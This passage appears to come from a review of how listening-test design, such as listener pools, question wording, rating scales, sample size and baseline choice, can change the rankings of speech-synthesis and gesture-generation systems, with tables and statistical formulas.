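| AMUSE | Pairwise comparison with ties | Preferred or tied 49% of the time |
| Semantic Gesticulator | Pairwise comparison with ties | No significant difference |

These results cannot be ranked against each other. A 45% win rate cannot be converted into a gap on a five-point scale, and AMUSE's 49% includes ties, so people preferred it outright less than 49% of the time. Semantic Gesticulator's result may only mean that the study was too small to find a difference. When Nagy and colleagues tested the six systems together, four came close to motion capture, while AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture fell far behind.

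Speech synthesis has a similar problem. Minixhofer et al. tested 20 open TTS systems from 2022 to 2024 with 200 listeners. For three of these systems, the developers had reported scores within 0.05 of real speech, and for four more they had reported that listeners preferred the system to real speech. In the joint test, real speech had a mean opinion score of 3.70, and the best system, E2-TTS, scored 3.41.

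The joint test was harder in one respect, because it included noisy recordings, YouTube speech and children's speech as well as clean audiobooks. One result favoured the earlier claims, as a system called Vevo scored slightly above real speech when listeners compared the two, though well within the margin of error. But the gap was very large for some systems. NaturalSpeech 2, which its developers had described as close to human quality, scored 2.05 and came 19th of the 20. That score may reflect a poor copy, because Minixhofer et al. had to use third-party copies of some systems and Microsoft has not released its own NaturalSpeech 2.

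### Baselines in speech papers of 2025 and 2026

Papers that name the same baseline may have tested very different models, even though speech researchers can often download a checkpoint, or trained model. *DiFlow-TTS* (2025) and *BareWave* (2026) both introduced TTS systems and compared them with F5-TTS, an open system from 2024. *DiFlow-TTS* used two versions of F5-TTS. One was the official checkpoint, trained on 100,000 hours of speech, and the other was another team's copy, trained on 500 hours. *BareWave* used a copy that its developers had trained on 19,400 hours. A claim to have beaten F5-TTS could therefore refer to any of three models, one of which had 200 times as much training data as another.

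Retrained baselines are better for comparing designs, while released checkpoints are better for choosing which system to use. BareWave's developers trained F5-TTS and E2-TTS on the same recordings as their own system, so any difference in results should come from the design and not the amount of data. However, they kept the default vocoder and settings, which may not be the best ones for a model trained on other data. They also included CosyVoice 2 as released, so that comparison mixes the effects of design and training data. They copied the figures for FireRedTTS from the F5-TTS paper and marked them as copied.

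Cooper and colleagues advise against this kind of copying for listening scores and recommend that researchers include the rival systems in their own test. Context also affects automatic measures, though less. *SURE-EVAL* compared published figures with results from one uniform procedure and found that unreported choices in running and scoring a system could substantially change the interpretation of a result.

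The baselines also tend to be old for the field. DiFlow-TTS appeared in September 2025, and most of its baselines date from 2023 and 2024. BareWave appeared in June 2026, and its outside baselines all date from 2024. By then, systems built on large language models had become dominant, according to *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which argues for more responsible evaluation of TTS. It names Qwen3-TTS and OmniVoice, both from 2026, and BareWave's baselines include neither. In gesture research, *SemGes* (2025) tested its system against motion capture, DiffSHEG from 2024 and CaMN, which was three years old.

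*SwiftAudio* (2026), a paper on generating sounds from text descriptions, reports its baselines clearly. It lists the exact download location of each of the four rival checkpoints and states that all the main results come from running those files. Readers can check which version of each rival was tested, but they can't tell from the list whether the developers chose the strongest rivals.

### What researchers can reasonably compare with

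Researchers can fairly defend their choice of baselines on the grounds that they can test only what others have released. DiFlow-TTS's developers describe their comparison as a best effort with public code and checkpoints. Nagy and colleagues accept that nobody can compare every system with every other, especially when the systems use different data or have no public code. Adapting each extra baseline also takes time, and a faulty adaptation may make the comparison worse.

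A baseline published with a dataset already works on that data, and many teams use it, which gives their tests a common point of comparison. For this reason, CaMN was the most common baseline in the user studies covered by the 2024 survey. But when a paper compares its system only with such a baseline, a win doesn't show whether the system is better than other good ones.

Some compromises favour the baselines instead. MaskGCT, a baseline for DiFlow-TTS, needs the length of the speech as an input, so DiFlow-TTS's developers gave it the length of the real recording. ConvoFusion's and RAG-Gesture's developers gave some baselines a short stretch of real movement to start from, which gives some indication of the speaker's style, but did not give it to their own systems.

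A listening or viewing test needs only a system's output, so missing code is a weaker excuse for leaving a system out of a comparison. If researchers share their clips, others can test against them without running the model. None of the papers in the 2024 survey had released its test videos, but the GENEA organisers had released theirs in 2020, and at least two later papers reused them. Nagy and colleagues have since published more than 750 videos from their joint test. A team can use these only if it generates gestures for the same speech and shows them on the same character, and the clips will become outdated unless someone keeps adding new systems.

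## Can the wording of the question, the rating scale or the choice of listeners reverse a ranking?

Two listening tests can use the same clips and still rank the systems differently if they use different listeners, questions or rating scales. Many papers don't report these choices. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) examined 80 papers from Interspeech 2022 that reported a MOS test. None gave enough detail for another team to repeat the test. Sixty-two did not name the platform that supplied the listeners, 51 did not give the instructions, and 68 did not explain how the researchers kept out unreliable raters. Only nine reported where the listeners lived.

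### The same 200 clips in twelve tests

To find out whether such details matter, Chiang and colleagues played the same 200 clips in twelve MOS tests. The clips were of 50 sentences from LJSpeech, a widely used set of recordings of one woman reading aloud. Each sentence was included in her own recording and in versions generated by Tacotron 2, FastSpeech 2 and VITS. VITS, published in 2021, generates the waveform itself, while the other two systems needed a separate vocoder. The researchers used released checkpoints from the ESPnet-TTS toolkit for all three systems and evened out the loudness of the clips.

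Nine people rated each clip in each test, so every mean is based on 450 ratings and has a 95% interval between ±0.07 and ±0.12. Unless a test varied the wording, listeners rated how natural, meaning human-sounding, each clip was. The five labels ran from "very unnatural" to "completely natural" speech.

Since the clips never changed, Chiang and colleagues expected a single correct ranking. Sorting the means gives four different ones.

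### Changing the listeners

Eight of the tests used the standard question with different groups of listeners. In six of them, the listeners came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. A "good work record" in the table means at least 1,000 completed tasks, with 95% or more approved. The single-country groups also had to meet this condition.

| Listeners | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
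|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| MTurk, good work record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| MTurk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| MTurk, USA | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| MTurk, UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| MTurk, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Prolific, USA | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Students in Taiwan | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

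VITS was the best synthesiser in all eight groups. FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2 changed places, but only Tacotron 2 ever led by more than the margin of error. If two means have margins $m_A$ and $m_B$, the margin on their difference is roughly $\sqrt{m_A^2 + m_B^2}$. FastSpeech 2 led by 0.08 among all MTurk workers and by 0.09 among those with good records, within the margins of 0.13 and 0.11. Tacotron 2 led by 0.34 among workers who had passed the listening test, by 0.23 in the UK and by 0.21 on Prolific, and all three leads exceed their margins. A statistical tie in one group is compatible with a clear win in another, although Chiang and colleagues say that the result from the tested workers contradicts the earlier ones.

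Their listening test shows how poor some of the ratings may have been. They paid 90 MTurk workers with good records to listen to ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic voice, and pick the more natural clip in each pair. More than half of the workers showed no consistent preference for the human voice. Only the 29 who chose the human voice at least eight times out of ten could take part in the next MOS test. A person guessing at random would reach eight about 5% of the time, so about five of 90 guessers would have passed.

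This kind of screening also influences the result. The human voice leads afterwards partly because the screening admits people who prefer it to these same three systems. Without this screening, MTurk workers with good records gave VITS and the human recordings the same average score, 3.74, so a researcher could have reported that VITS matched human speech.

Careless raters can hide differences between systems, but they cannot easily reverse them. Suppose that a share $c$ of the raters ignore the audio, and that their ratings average $m$ for every system. The mean for system A is then $(1-c)\mu_A + cm$, where $\mu_A$ is the mean among attentive raters. The gap between two systems is

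$$(1-c)(\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

which shrinks as $c$ grows but never changes sign.

Carelessness is unlikely to be the only difference between the groups. The human voice beat FastSpeech 2 by 1.31 points among Prolific's American listeners and by 0.14 among MTurk's. For carelessness alone to shrink the gap that much, nearly 90% of the MTurk listeners would have had to ignore the audio. Chiang and colleagues suggest that listeners in different countries may differ in their headphones, the kinds of English they are used to and their tolerance of unnatural speech. MTurk also had no way to select people by their command of English.

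*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) later compared the two platforms with in-house experts in a MUSHRA test of four speech codecs. All three groups ranked the codecs in the same order. Prolific's scores were close to the experts', but MTurk's showed the same compression, bunching together near the top of the scale. Repeating both online tests months later gave almost the same results. MTurk needed about 25 responses per item for stable scores, and Prolific about 15.

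These listeners had to pass a hearing test and a training question, and the researchers removed people who too often rated the poor-quality anchor above the reference. Chiang and colleagues' ordinary MTurk workers faced no such checks. The codecs also ranged from an old signal-processing method at a low bit rate to neural ones, so the differences between them were probably easier to hear.

A listener's accent can also affect ratings. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners rated 24 codecs and TTS systems that reproduced speakers with ten English accents. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent rated naturalness 3.62 on average, and others rated it 3.49. The difference was not significant on human recordings alone, so Huang and colleagues suspect that the systems, most of which learned mainly from American speech, suited the mostly American listeners.

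Listener groups with different accents mostly agreed on the order of the systems. For naturalness, each group's average rank correlation with the others ranged from 0.52 for Welsh listeners to 0.90 for South African listeners. These averages are probably too high, because Huang and colleagues left out pairs of groups whose correlation was not statistically significant, and those pairs disagreed most. The groups were also very small, with 19 American listeners and only one Scottish listener.

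### Changing the instructions

For their other four tests, Chiang and colleagues used Prolific listeners in the USA whose first language was English, with nine different people in each test. In one test, listeners rated naturalness on a scale labelled with single words such as "Fair" and "Good". Another used the standard question and its longer labels. In the "distortion" test, listeners rated quality based on how distorted the speech was, with 5 meaning imperceptible distortion. The last test used the standard question with an instruction to consider fluency, prosody (rhythm and melody), intonation, distortion and noise.

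| Instruction | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 | 32 |
| Naturalness, longer labels | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 43 |
| Distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 52 |
| Naturalness, with a list of things to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 | 52 |

VITS was the best synthesiser, by 0.78, when listeners judged distortion. It was the worst when they had a list of things to consider, but only by 0.01, which is far too small to be meaningful. Across all twelve tests, the largest lead in each direction for each pair of systems was as follows.

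| Pair | Largest lead for the first system | Largest lead for the second system | Do the intervals support both orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2 | 0.34 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.11 | No |
| VITS and FastSpeech 2 | 0.98 ± 0.13 | 0.01 ± 0.15 | No |
| VITS and Tacotron 2 | 0.78 ± 0.14 | 0.15 ± 0.15 | Borderline |

VITS and Tacotron 2 are the only pair whose ranking might have strictly reversed. Tacotron 2's lead of 0.15 equals its margin of error, which is probably too small because it treats 450 ratings from nine people as independent.

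Chiang and colleagues' "Prolific, USA" and "longer labels" tests show how much the choice of nine people could matter. Both used the same clips, platform, country and question, and the only stated difference is that the "longer labels" test required English as a first language. Yet FastSpeech 2 scored 2.81 in one and 3.06 in the other, well outside the margin for that difference. VITS was 0.10 ahead of Tacotron 2 in one test and 0.09 behind in the other. Since changing the listeners was enough to swap these two systems, a swap of that size between two instructions cannot be attributed to the wording.

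The distortion result is much too large for that explanation. VITS scored 0.84 higher in the distortion test than in the "longer labels" test, while Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2 hardly changed. The likely reason is that VITS's audio was clean but something else about its speech, perhaps the rhythm or intonation, bothered listeners who were judging naturalness.

Scores also changed when listeners were told what to consider, though the instructions may not have changed what they considered. After the test with one-word labels, Chiang and colleagues asked the listeners what they had judged, and most named fluency, pronunciation, robotic sounds and noise. Listeners in the last test, where VITS scored 0.45 lower, were given nearly the same list. They spent 20 minutes longer on the 200 clips, so they may have noticed faults that the others missed. But each group had only nine people, so differences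 between the listeners could explain the result equally well.

### Changing the rating scale

Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, surveyed papers from the 2021 and 2022 Interspeech conferences and Speech Synthesis Workshops. Most did not report the scale's labels, its steps or the instructions, and many did not make clear whether listeners had rated naturalness or quality. Human recordings had a higher average MOS in papers that asked about quality than in those that asked about naturalness. A gap between one paper's naturalness score and another's quality score may therefore come only from the question.

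The surveyed papers used different recordings and listeners, so that gap may have other causes. Kirkland and colleagues also ran several of their own listening tests on the same clips. The tests differed in the steps of the scale and in what listeners were asked to rate, and both differences affected some systems' scores. A change that affects only some systems' scores can also change the ranking.

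The step size of the rating scale could in principle reverse a ranking through rounding. Suppose that every listener has an impression of 4.4 for system A, while system B's clips leave impressions of 3.6 and 4.6 in equal numbers. On a whole-point scale, A gets 4 and B gets equal numbers of 4s and 5s, so B ranks higher, by 4.5 to 4. On a half-point scale, A gets 4.5 and B gets equal numbers of 3.5s and 4.5s, so A ranks higher, by 4.5 to 4. This reversal requires listeners to have almost identical impressions of the same clip. Real listeners differ by a point or more, so their rounding errors mostly cancel out. Nine of the 80 papers in Chiang and colleagues' survey used half-point steps, so comparisons between scales with different steps do occur.

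### When a shift in scores changes the order

Whether a change of test alters a ranking depends on how far apart the systems are to begin with. If system A leads system B by $g$ in one test, and moving to another test changes their scores by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, the new lead is

$$g' = g + \delta_A - \delta_B.$$

If system A scores $g$ higher than system B, their order reverses only if B gains more than $g$ relative to A. Shifting every system's score by 0.6 doesn't change the order, but a relative shift of 0.1 can swap two systems that are 0.05 apart.

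Chiang and colleagues' systems were close enough for small shifts to change their ranking. With one-word labels, VITS scored 0.24 higher than Tacotron 2. With the list of things to consider, VITS's score fell by 0.45 and Tacotron 2's by only 0.06, which put Tacotron 2 ahead by 0.15.

Changing the listeners produced some of the largest shifts in the study. For example, FastSpeech 2 scored 3.73 with American MTurk workers but 2.64 with British ones.

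Among the four wordings, the distortion question produced the largest shift, probably because it singled out one quality at which VITS was unusually good.

### Different questions with different correct answers

If listeners judge distortion in one test and naturalness in another, the two tests can rank systems differently and both be right. *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis* (Dall, Yamagishi and King, 2014) showed that adding a few words to the instructions can change what people judge. In the study, 32 native English speakers heard recordings of two people, some from a real conversation and some read aloud, and rated how natural the sentences were from 1 to 5. The instructions for one group of listeners added "if you were having a conversation", those for a second group added "if somebody was reading aloud", and those for a third group added nothing.

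Without the five extra words about reading aloud, conversational speech scored 4.23 and read speech 2.98. With them, the scores were 3.74 and 3.67, and the difference was no longer significant.

The two kinds of sentence also differed in content, so Dall and colleagues tested the speaking style and the words separately. To test the style, they had one woman read aloud sentences from her earlier conversation, and listeners compared the two versions. To test the words, they showed people only text, either written prose or transcribed conversation, and asked them to imagine hearing it. Thirty new participants, in three groups, did both tasks.

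| Instruction | Read speech | Conversational speech | Written prose | Transcribed conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 2.79 | 4.29 | 3.36 | 3.72 |
| As conversation | 2.99 | 4.09 | 2.73 | 3.81 |
| As reading aloud | 3.36 | 4.07 | 3.76 | 3.07 |

When people heard the same words in both styles, they preferred conversational speech whatever the instruction was. When they saw only text, their preference depended on the instruction. Transcribed conversation scored 1.08 higher when they imagined a conversation, and written prose scored 0.69 higher when they imagined someone reading. Both differences were highly significant, so this is a strict reversal. It makes sense, because a sentence from a novel sounds odd in a chat. The experiment used no synthetic speech, but it shows that listeners asked how "natural" speech is must decide for themselves what the speech is for.

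The rankings of recent TTS systems can also reverse when listeners judge a different quality. Huang and colleagues tested 15 voice-cloning systems, which imitate a speaker from a short recording. CosyVoice 2 was the most natural, scoring 4.43 to MaskGCT's 3.76. When listeners rated whether the voice matched the speaker in the recording, MaskGCT came first with 4.59 and CosyVoice 2 scored 4.24. Both differences, 0.67 and 0.35, are well above their margins of about 0.09. MaskGCT ranked only tenth on naturalness, so readers' impression of it would depend heavily on which question a paper reported.

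The human recordings also changed rank with the question, coming ninth for naturalness, behind several TTS systems and codecs, and first for both speaker and accent similarity. Huang and colleagues attribute the low naturalness rank to audible flaws in the recordings, which the cloning systems did not always copy.

A study of voice reconstruction used two questions that are more alike, but the rankings differ even more. Voice reconstruction gives people with speech disorders a synthetic voice that is easy to understand but still sounds like them. *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (Sanchez, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 TTS systems on recordings of 193 people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or Down syndrome. It used best-worst scaling, with four samples per screen.

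One group of 46 listeners judged how intelligible the speech was and ignored whether it sounded like the same person. Another group of 47 judged how well it reconstructed the voice, by comparing it with how they imagined the person had sounded before the disorder. Both groups knew that the voices were for a communication aid.

StyleTTS2 ranked first for intelligibility and 11th for reconstruction, while IndexTTS2 ranked first for reconstruction and sixth for intelligibility. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.12, so a system's rank on one question barely predicts its rank on the other.

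The published scores are logarithms of each system's estimated strength, so a difference between two scores can be converted into odds.

| System | Intelligibility score (rank) | Reconstruction score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleTTS2 | 2.45 (1) | −0.79 (11) |
| OpenVoice | 2.24 (3) | −1.53 (17) |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2.21 (4) | 0.79 (2) |
| IndexTTS2 | 1.92 (6) | 0.96 (1) |
| E2-TTS | 0.20 (11) | 0.67 (3) |

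Listeners would prefer OpenVoice to E2-TTS by about 8 to 1 for intelligibility, but for reconstruction they would prefer E2-TTS by about 9 to 1. Each system appeared roughly 200 times or more on each question, so a reversal this large is not due to chance. StyleTTS2's lead over IndexTTS2 for intelligibility, at odds of about 1.7 to 1, is much less certain.

The systems differ because making speech clearer can conflict with preserving the speaker's voice. A system can make disordered speech clearer by replacing it with a generic clear voice, but the result no longer sounds like the speaker. OpenVoice had the lowest automatic score for similarity to the speaker, which fits that explanation. Qwen3-TTS did well on both questions, so not every system has to sacrifice one aim for the other.

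### Repeats with current systems

Chiang and colleagues tested systems that date from 2018 to 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole set of tests with newer ones. Several 2026 experiments changed the wording of the question or the choice of listeners in tests of more recent speech technology, with mixed results.

The ranking stayed the same in the test closest to theirs in design. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 20 Japanese learners of English and four Americans. It compared the cleaned-up recordings with versions that BigVGAN (a neural vocoder), EnCodec (a neural codec) and WORLD (an older vocoder) had each taken apart and rebuilt. Of the 320 people who rated the clips, half were native speakers of English and half of Japanese. Separate groups rated how natural the speech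 sounded, how human-like it was, how natural it was as native speech, or how natural it was as non-native speech.

The cleaned-up recordings and BigVGAN generally ranked highest, followed by EnCodec and then WORLD. Across the eight combinations of question and listener group, the ratings of the Japanese speakers' clips departed from this order only twice, each time by 0.02 points, far less than the margin of error.

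The wording did change how easily listeners could tell the systems apart. Japanese listeners scored the cleaned-up recordings 0.59 higher than WORLD when asked about human-likeness, but only 0.08 apart when asked about naturalness as native speech. Onda and colleagues suggest that a question about native speech makes people listen to the accent and overlook the damage done by the software. A researcher who asked only about native speech could therefore miss a real difference in quality between two systems.

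Japanese listeners scored the Japanese speakers higher than English listeners did, on every question and for every version. All four versions copied the same accents, so this bias affected them alike. If one system produced a stronger accent than another, the bias could change their ranking.

In *Is Natural Always Appropriate?* (Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the order of five TTS systems depended on the role listeners had in mind. The listeners, 150 native English speakers, rated the systems for human-likeness and for how convincing they were in five roles. Kokoro, a small open model, did well as an AI assistant and as a reader but badly in spontaneous conversation. Kyutai-TTS, which was trained on raw conversations, showed the opposite pattern.

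Human-likeness was a poor guide to a voice's suitability for some roles. The rank correlation between the two was 0.47 for an actor and 0.38 for a reader, but 0.08 for an animated character and −0.44 for an assistant. Woszczyk and colleagues think listeners may expect an assistant to sound a little robotic. Listeners agreed only weakly about the synthetic voices (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each system also had only one voice, so the results may partly reflect the voices chosen.

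The best evidence on current commercial systems comes from *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems from six companies. Each system used eight voices to speak 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Listeners heard the customer's line and then two systems speaking the same reply. A randomly chosen half of the 455 listeners picked the one that sounded more like a real person, and the other half picked the one they would prefer to talk to. Both groups heard the same pairs.

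Girard and colleagues estimated how often listeners would choose each system over an average one. Cartesia ranked first for preference and was almost level with Rime at the top for human-likeness, while OpenAI ranked last for both. The other four systems changed rank between preference and human-likeness.

| System | Chosen as more human | Chosen to talk to | Is the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
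| Rime | 68% | 49% | Yes |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% | No |
| Google | 33% | 49% | Yes |

These estimates imply that Rime would beat ElevenLabs about 67% of the time for human-likeness but only about 38% of the time for preference. Girard and colleagues tested each system's change between the two questions rather than each pair of systems, so this does not prove a strict reversal for that pair. The changes can't be explained just by people answering one question more consistently than the other, because all the gaps between systems would then have grown or shrunk in proportion, and they did not (p < 0.001).

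The spread in human-likeness between voices of the same system was about 82% as large as the spread between systems, and for preference it was 73% as large. A company's rank in a test with one voice per system therefore depends heavily on which voice the researchers pick.

The question also determines whether a system appears to match humans. In a separate test, Girard and colleagues paired each system with the original actor. When asked which was more human, listeners chose the systems 19% of the time on average, and every system lost significantly. When asked which they preferred, listeners chose the systems 36% of the time on average, and Cartesia reached 49%, level with the actors. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *The State Of TTS*. Systems that had reportedly matched human speech in side-by-side comparisons often failed when listeners had to say whether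 a speaker was human.

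## How many listeners and which sentences does a stable ranking need?

Chance alone can put the worse of two systems ahead, because each score is an average of a limited number of ratings. Suppose that system A is truly better than system B by $d$ points, that the ratings of each system have a standard deviation of $s$, and that each system gets $N$ independent ratings. The measured gap then varies from test to test with a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/N}$, and the probability that B finishes ahead is

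$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2/N}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If the true gap is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, 100 ratings per system give a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the gap itself. The worse system comes out ahead about 24% of the time. With 1,000 ratings each, this happens about 1% of the time.

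| True gap | 100 ratings each | 150 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In these swaps, the worse system's lead is rarely statistically significant. With a gap of 0.1 and 100 ratings per system, a test at the 5% threshold usually finds no significant difference. It finds A significantly better about one time in ten, and B less than one time in 200.

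Yasuda and Toda (2023), in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, calculated that a 95% interval of ±0.1 requires about 1,000 ratings per system, and an interval of ±0.05 about 4,000. These figures are pessimistic because they treat every rating as either the top or the bottom of the scale, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6. With a standard deviation of 1, about 400 ratings are enough for ±0.1. They also examined real ratings of 175 synthesisers, from the data for a 2022 contest in predicting listeners' scores. With an average of 227 ratings per system, the intervals of neighbouring systems overlapped too much to rank them with confidence.

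Recent comparisons also struggle to separate systems with similar scores. Minixhofer et al. tested 20 systems. Adjacent systems in the ranking are about 0.075 points apart on average, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.15. Two systems that far apart would swap places in about a quarter of repeated tests. E2-TTS came first, but its lead over each of the next five systems is within the margin of error.

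### Many ratings from few listeners

These calculations assume independent ratings, but ratings from the same listener are related. Fifty ratings from one strict person therefore say less about a system than 50 ratings from 50 people. If each listener gives $m$ ratings, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in ratings comes from differences between listeners, the effective number of ratings is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

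With a $\rho$ of 0.2, 1,000 ratings are worth about 93 independent ones if 20 people give 50 each, but about 833 if 500 people give two each.

Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 listening tests at Google within about a year. Each MOS test covered one system, with about 1,000 clips and one rating per clip. A system's two scores differed by 0.068 on average, which is 2.83 times the 0.024 predicted by the usual formula for the standard error.

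They then estimated the error again by resampling whole listeners instead of single ratings, and the predicted difference rose to 0.069. When they randomly assigned the ratings to made-up listeners, the estimate fell almost to its earlier level. The extra uncertainty therefore came from real differences between listeners.

With a standard error 2.83 times larger, 1,000 ratings give only as much precision as about 125 independent ones. If the true gap is 0.1, the chance of ranking the two systems in the wrong order rises from 1% to about 21%. Comparing two such tests with the usual formula at the 5% threshold would also show a significant difference between equally good systems almost half the time.

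This is close to a worst case, because different people may have rated the two systems. In a Blizzard test, every listener rates every system, so a strict listener lowers all the systems' scores without changing the gaps between them. Differences in taste can still change those gaps, since one person may mind a buzzing voice more than a badly joined one.

In *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023) report that individual raters' behaviour changes over time and that giving each rater fewer clips makes results more reproducible at no extra cost.

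### How many listeners researchers use

Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, counted the listeners in speech-synthesis papers from the 2014 Interspeech conference. More than 60% of the studies had 20 listeners or fewer, and about 40% had 10 or fewer.

A reanalysis of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, in which 194 people rated ten synthesisers and a human voice, examined how many listeners are enough. It used 1,000 random subsets of listeners at each size and compared their results with those from the full group. For naturalness, the number of significant differences became stable only with more than 30 listeners.

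The ranking stabilized faster. With 30 paid listeners, Kendall's tau between the subset's ranking and the full ranking was above 0.98, or roughly one swapped pair in every two subsets. Most of the remaining disagreement came from two pairs of systems, I and L, and H and F, which repeatedly swapped places. As Wester and colleagues acknowledge, the full ranking includes the subset's own ratings, so tau somewhat overstates the agreement.

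They recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings per score in controlled conditions, and considerably more online, where the volunteers' ratings were noisier. By the table above, 150 independent ratings will almost always put two systems in the right order if the systems differ by 0.3, but will put them in the wrong order about one time in five if they differ by 0.1. The advice suits a test like Blizzard 2013, whose systems varied widely, better than a comparison of the best current systems.

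No one seems to have repeated the count for recent papers. Wagner, Beskow and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, still listed having too few participants as a common flaw. Some newer studies meet the 30-listener minimum. Sanchez and colleagues met it in their voice-reconstruction test, and Minixhofer et al. recruited 50 listeners for each of four kinds of speech.

Recruiting enough listeners is harder for languages with fewer available raters. *ParsVoice* (2025), a collection of Persian speech, had 42 volunteers but kept only the 22 who had rated at least ten items. With about seven listeners per item, the average scores had a reliability of 0.82 for naturalness and 0.59 for similarity to the speaker, so noise made up roughly 18% and 41% of their variation, respectively. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) uses a lower threshold than Wester and colleagues, treating significance tests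 between pairs of systems as exploratory if there are fewer than 16 native raters.

### Repeated tests that agree

Much of the evidence for the stability of listening tests comes from telephone and noise-reduction research. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, ran an online version of a laboratory test of telephone speech with 50 kinds of degradation. With 96 ratings for each kind in both tests, the rank correlation between online and laboratory scores was 0.92. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) reports two runs of the same material on separate days, with rank correlations with the laboratory of 0.93 in the first run and 0.87 in the second, which had a tenth as many ratings.

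Scores can change between test settings while the ranking stays mostly the same. In *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020), online and laboratory ratings of speech quality had a correlation of 0.93, although they typically differed by about 0.7 points.

Naderi and Cutler also tested four noise-reduction programs on five days, with new raters each day and a target of five ratings for each of 700 clips. The table shows how much each program improved on the untreated noisy speech.

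| Program | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Program 1 was best and program 4 worst every day. Programs 2 and 3 were never more than 0.03 apart, and each ranked above the other on two days. About 3,500 ratings per program were not enough to settle their order, but a difference that small would probably matter little to a researcher choosing between them.

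A high correlation between two runs does not guarantee that close systems keep their order. If the true scores of the systems in a test have a variance of $V$, and each measured score has a standard error of $e$, the expected correlation between two runs is roughly

$$r = \frac{V}{V + e^2}.$$

If $e$ is 0.1 and the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the correlation is 0.98. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the correlation is 0.5, although the listeners are just as reliable.

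Camp and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between systems' original and repeated MOS. The correlation was only 0.60 for the MOS gaps between pairs of similar systems, which are the pairs developers usually want to compare. It rose to 0.89 when they paired each system with a random other one.

Repeated tests also use the same question, platform and type of listener, so their agreement shows only that chance has a limited effect under those conditions. CosyVoice 2 beat MaskGCT on naturalness but lost to it on similarity to the speaker because these are different qualities. More listeners would have measured both more precisely, but the two rankings would still have differed.

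### Which sentences

A system may read one sentence well and the next badly, so a ranking also depends on the choice of text. Blizzard's organisers use a Latin square so that no listener hears the same sentence twice. Each group of listeners hears every system and every sentence, but the pairings differ between groups, and the groups together cover every combination. Wester and colleagues compared the groups in the 2013 data and found that a system's average changed substantially from one group to another. The groups differed in both listeners and pairings, so either could have caused the change.

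The uncertainty in the gap between two systems has three sources, and extra ratings remove only one of them. With $L$ listeners, $J$ sentences and $N$ ratings per system, the variance of the measured gap is approximately

$$\frac{\tau_L^2}{L} + \frac{\tau_J^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $\tau_L$ is how much the gap varies from listener to listener, $\tau_J$ is how much it varies from sentence to sentence, and $\sigma$ is the remaining noise in each rating. To illustrate with invented values, let both $\tau$s be 0.5, $\sigma$ be 1 and the true gap be 0.1. A test with 1,000 ratings per system, 100 listeners and 100 sentences will put the worse system ahead about 12% of the time. If it has only ten sentences or only ten listeners, the figure is about 28%.

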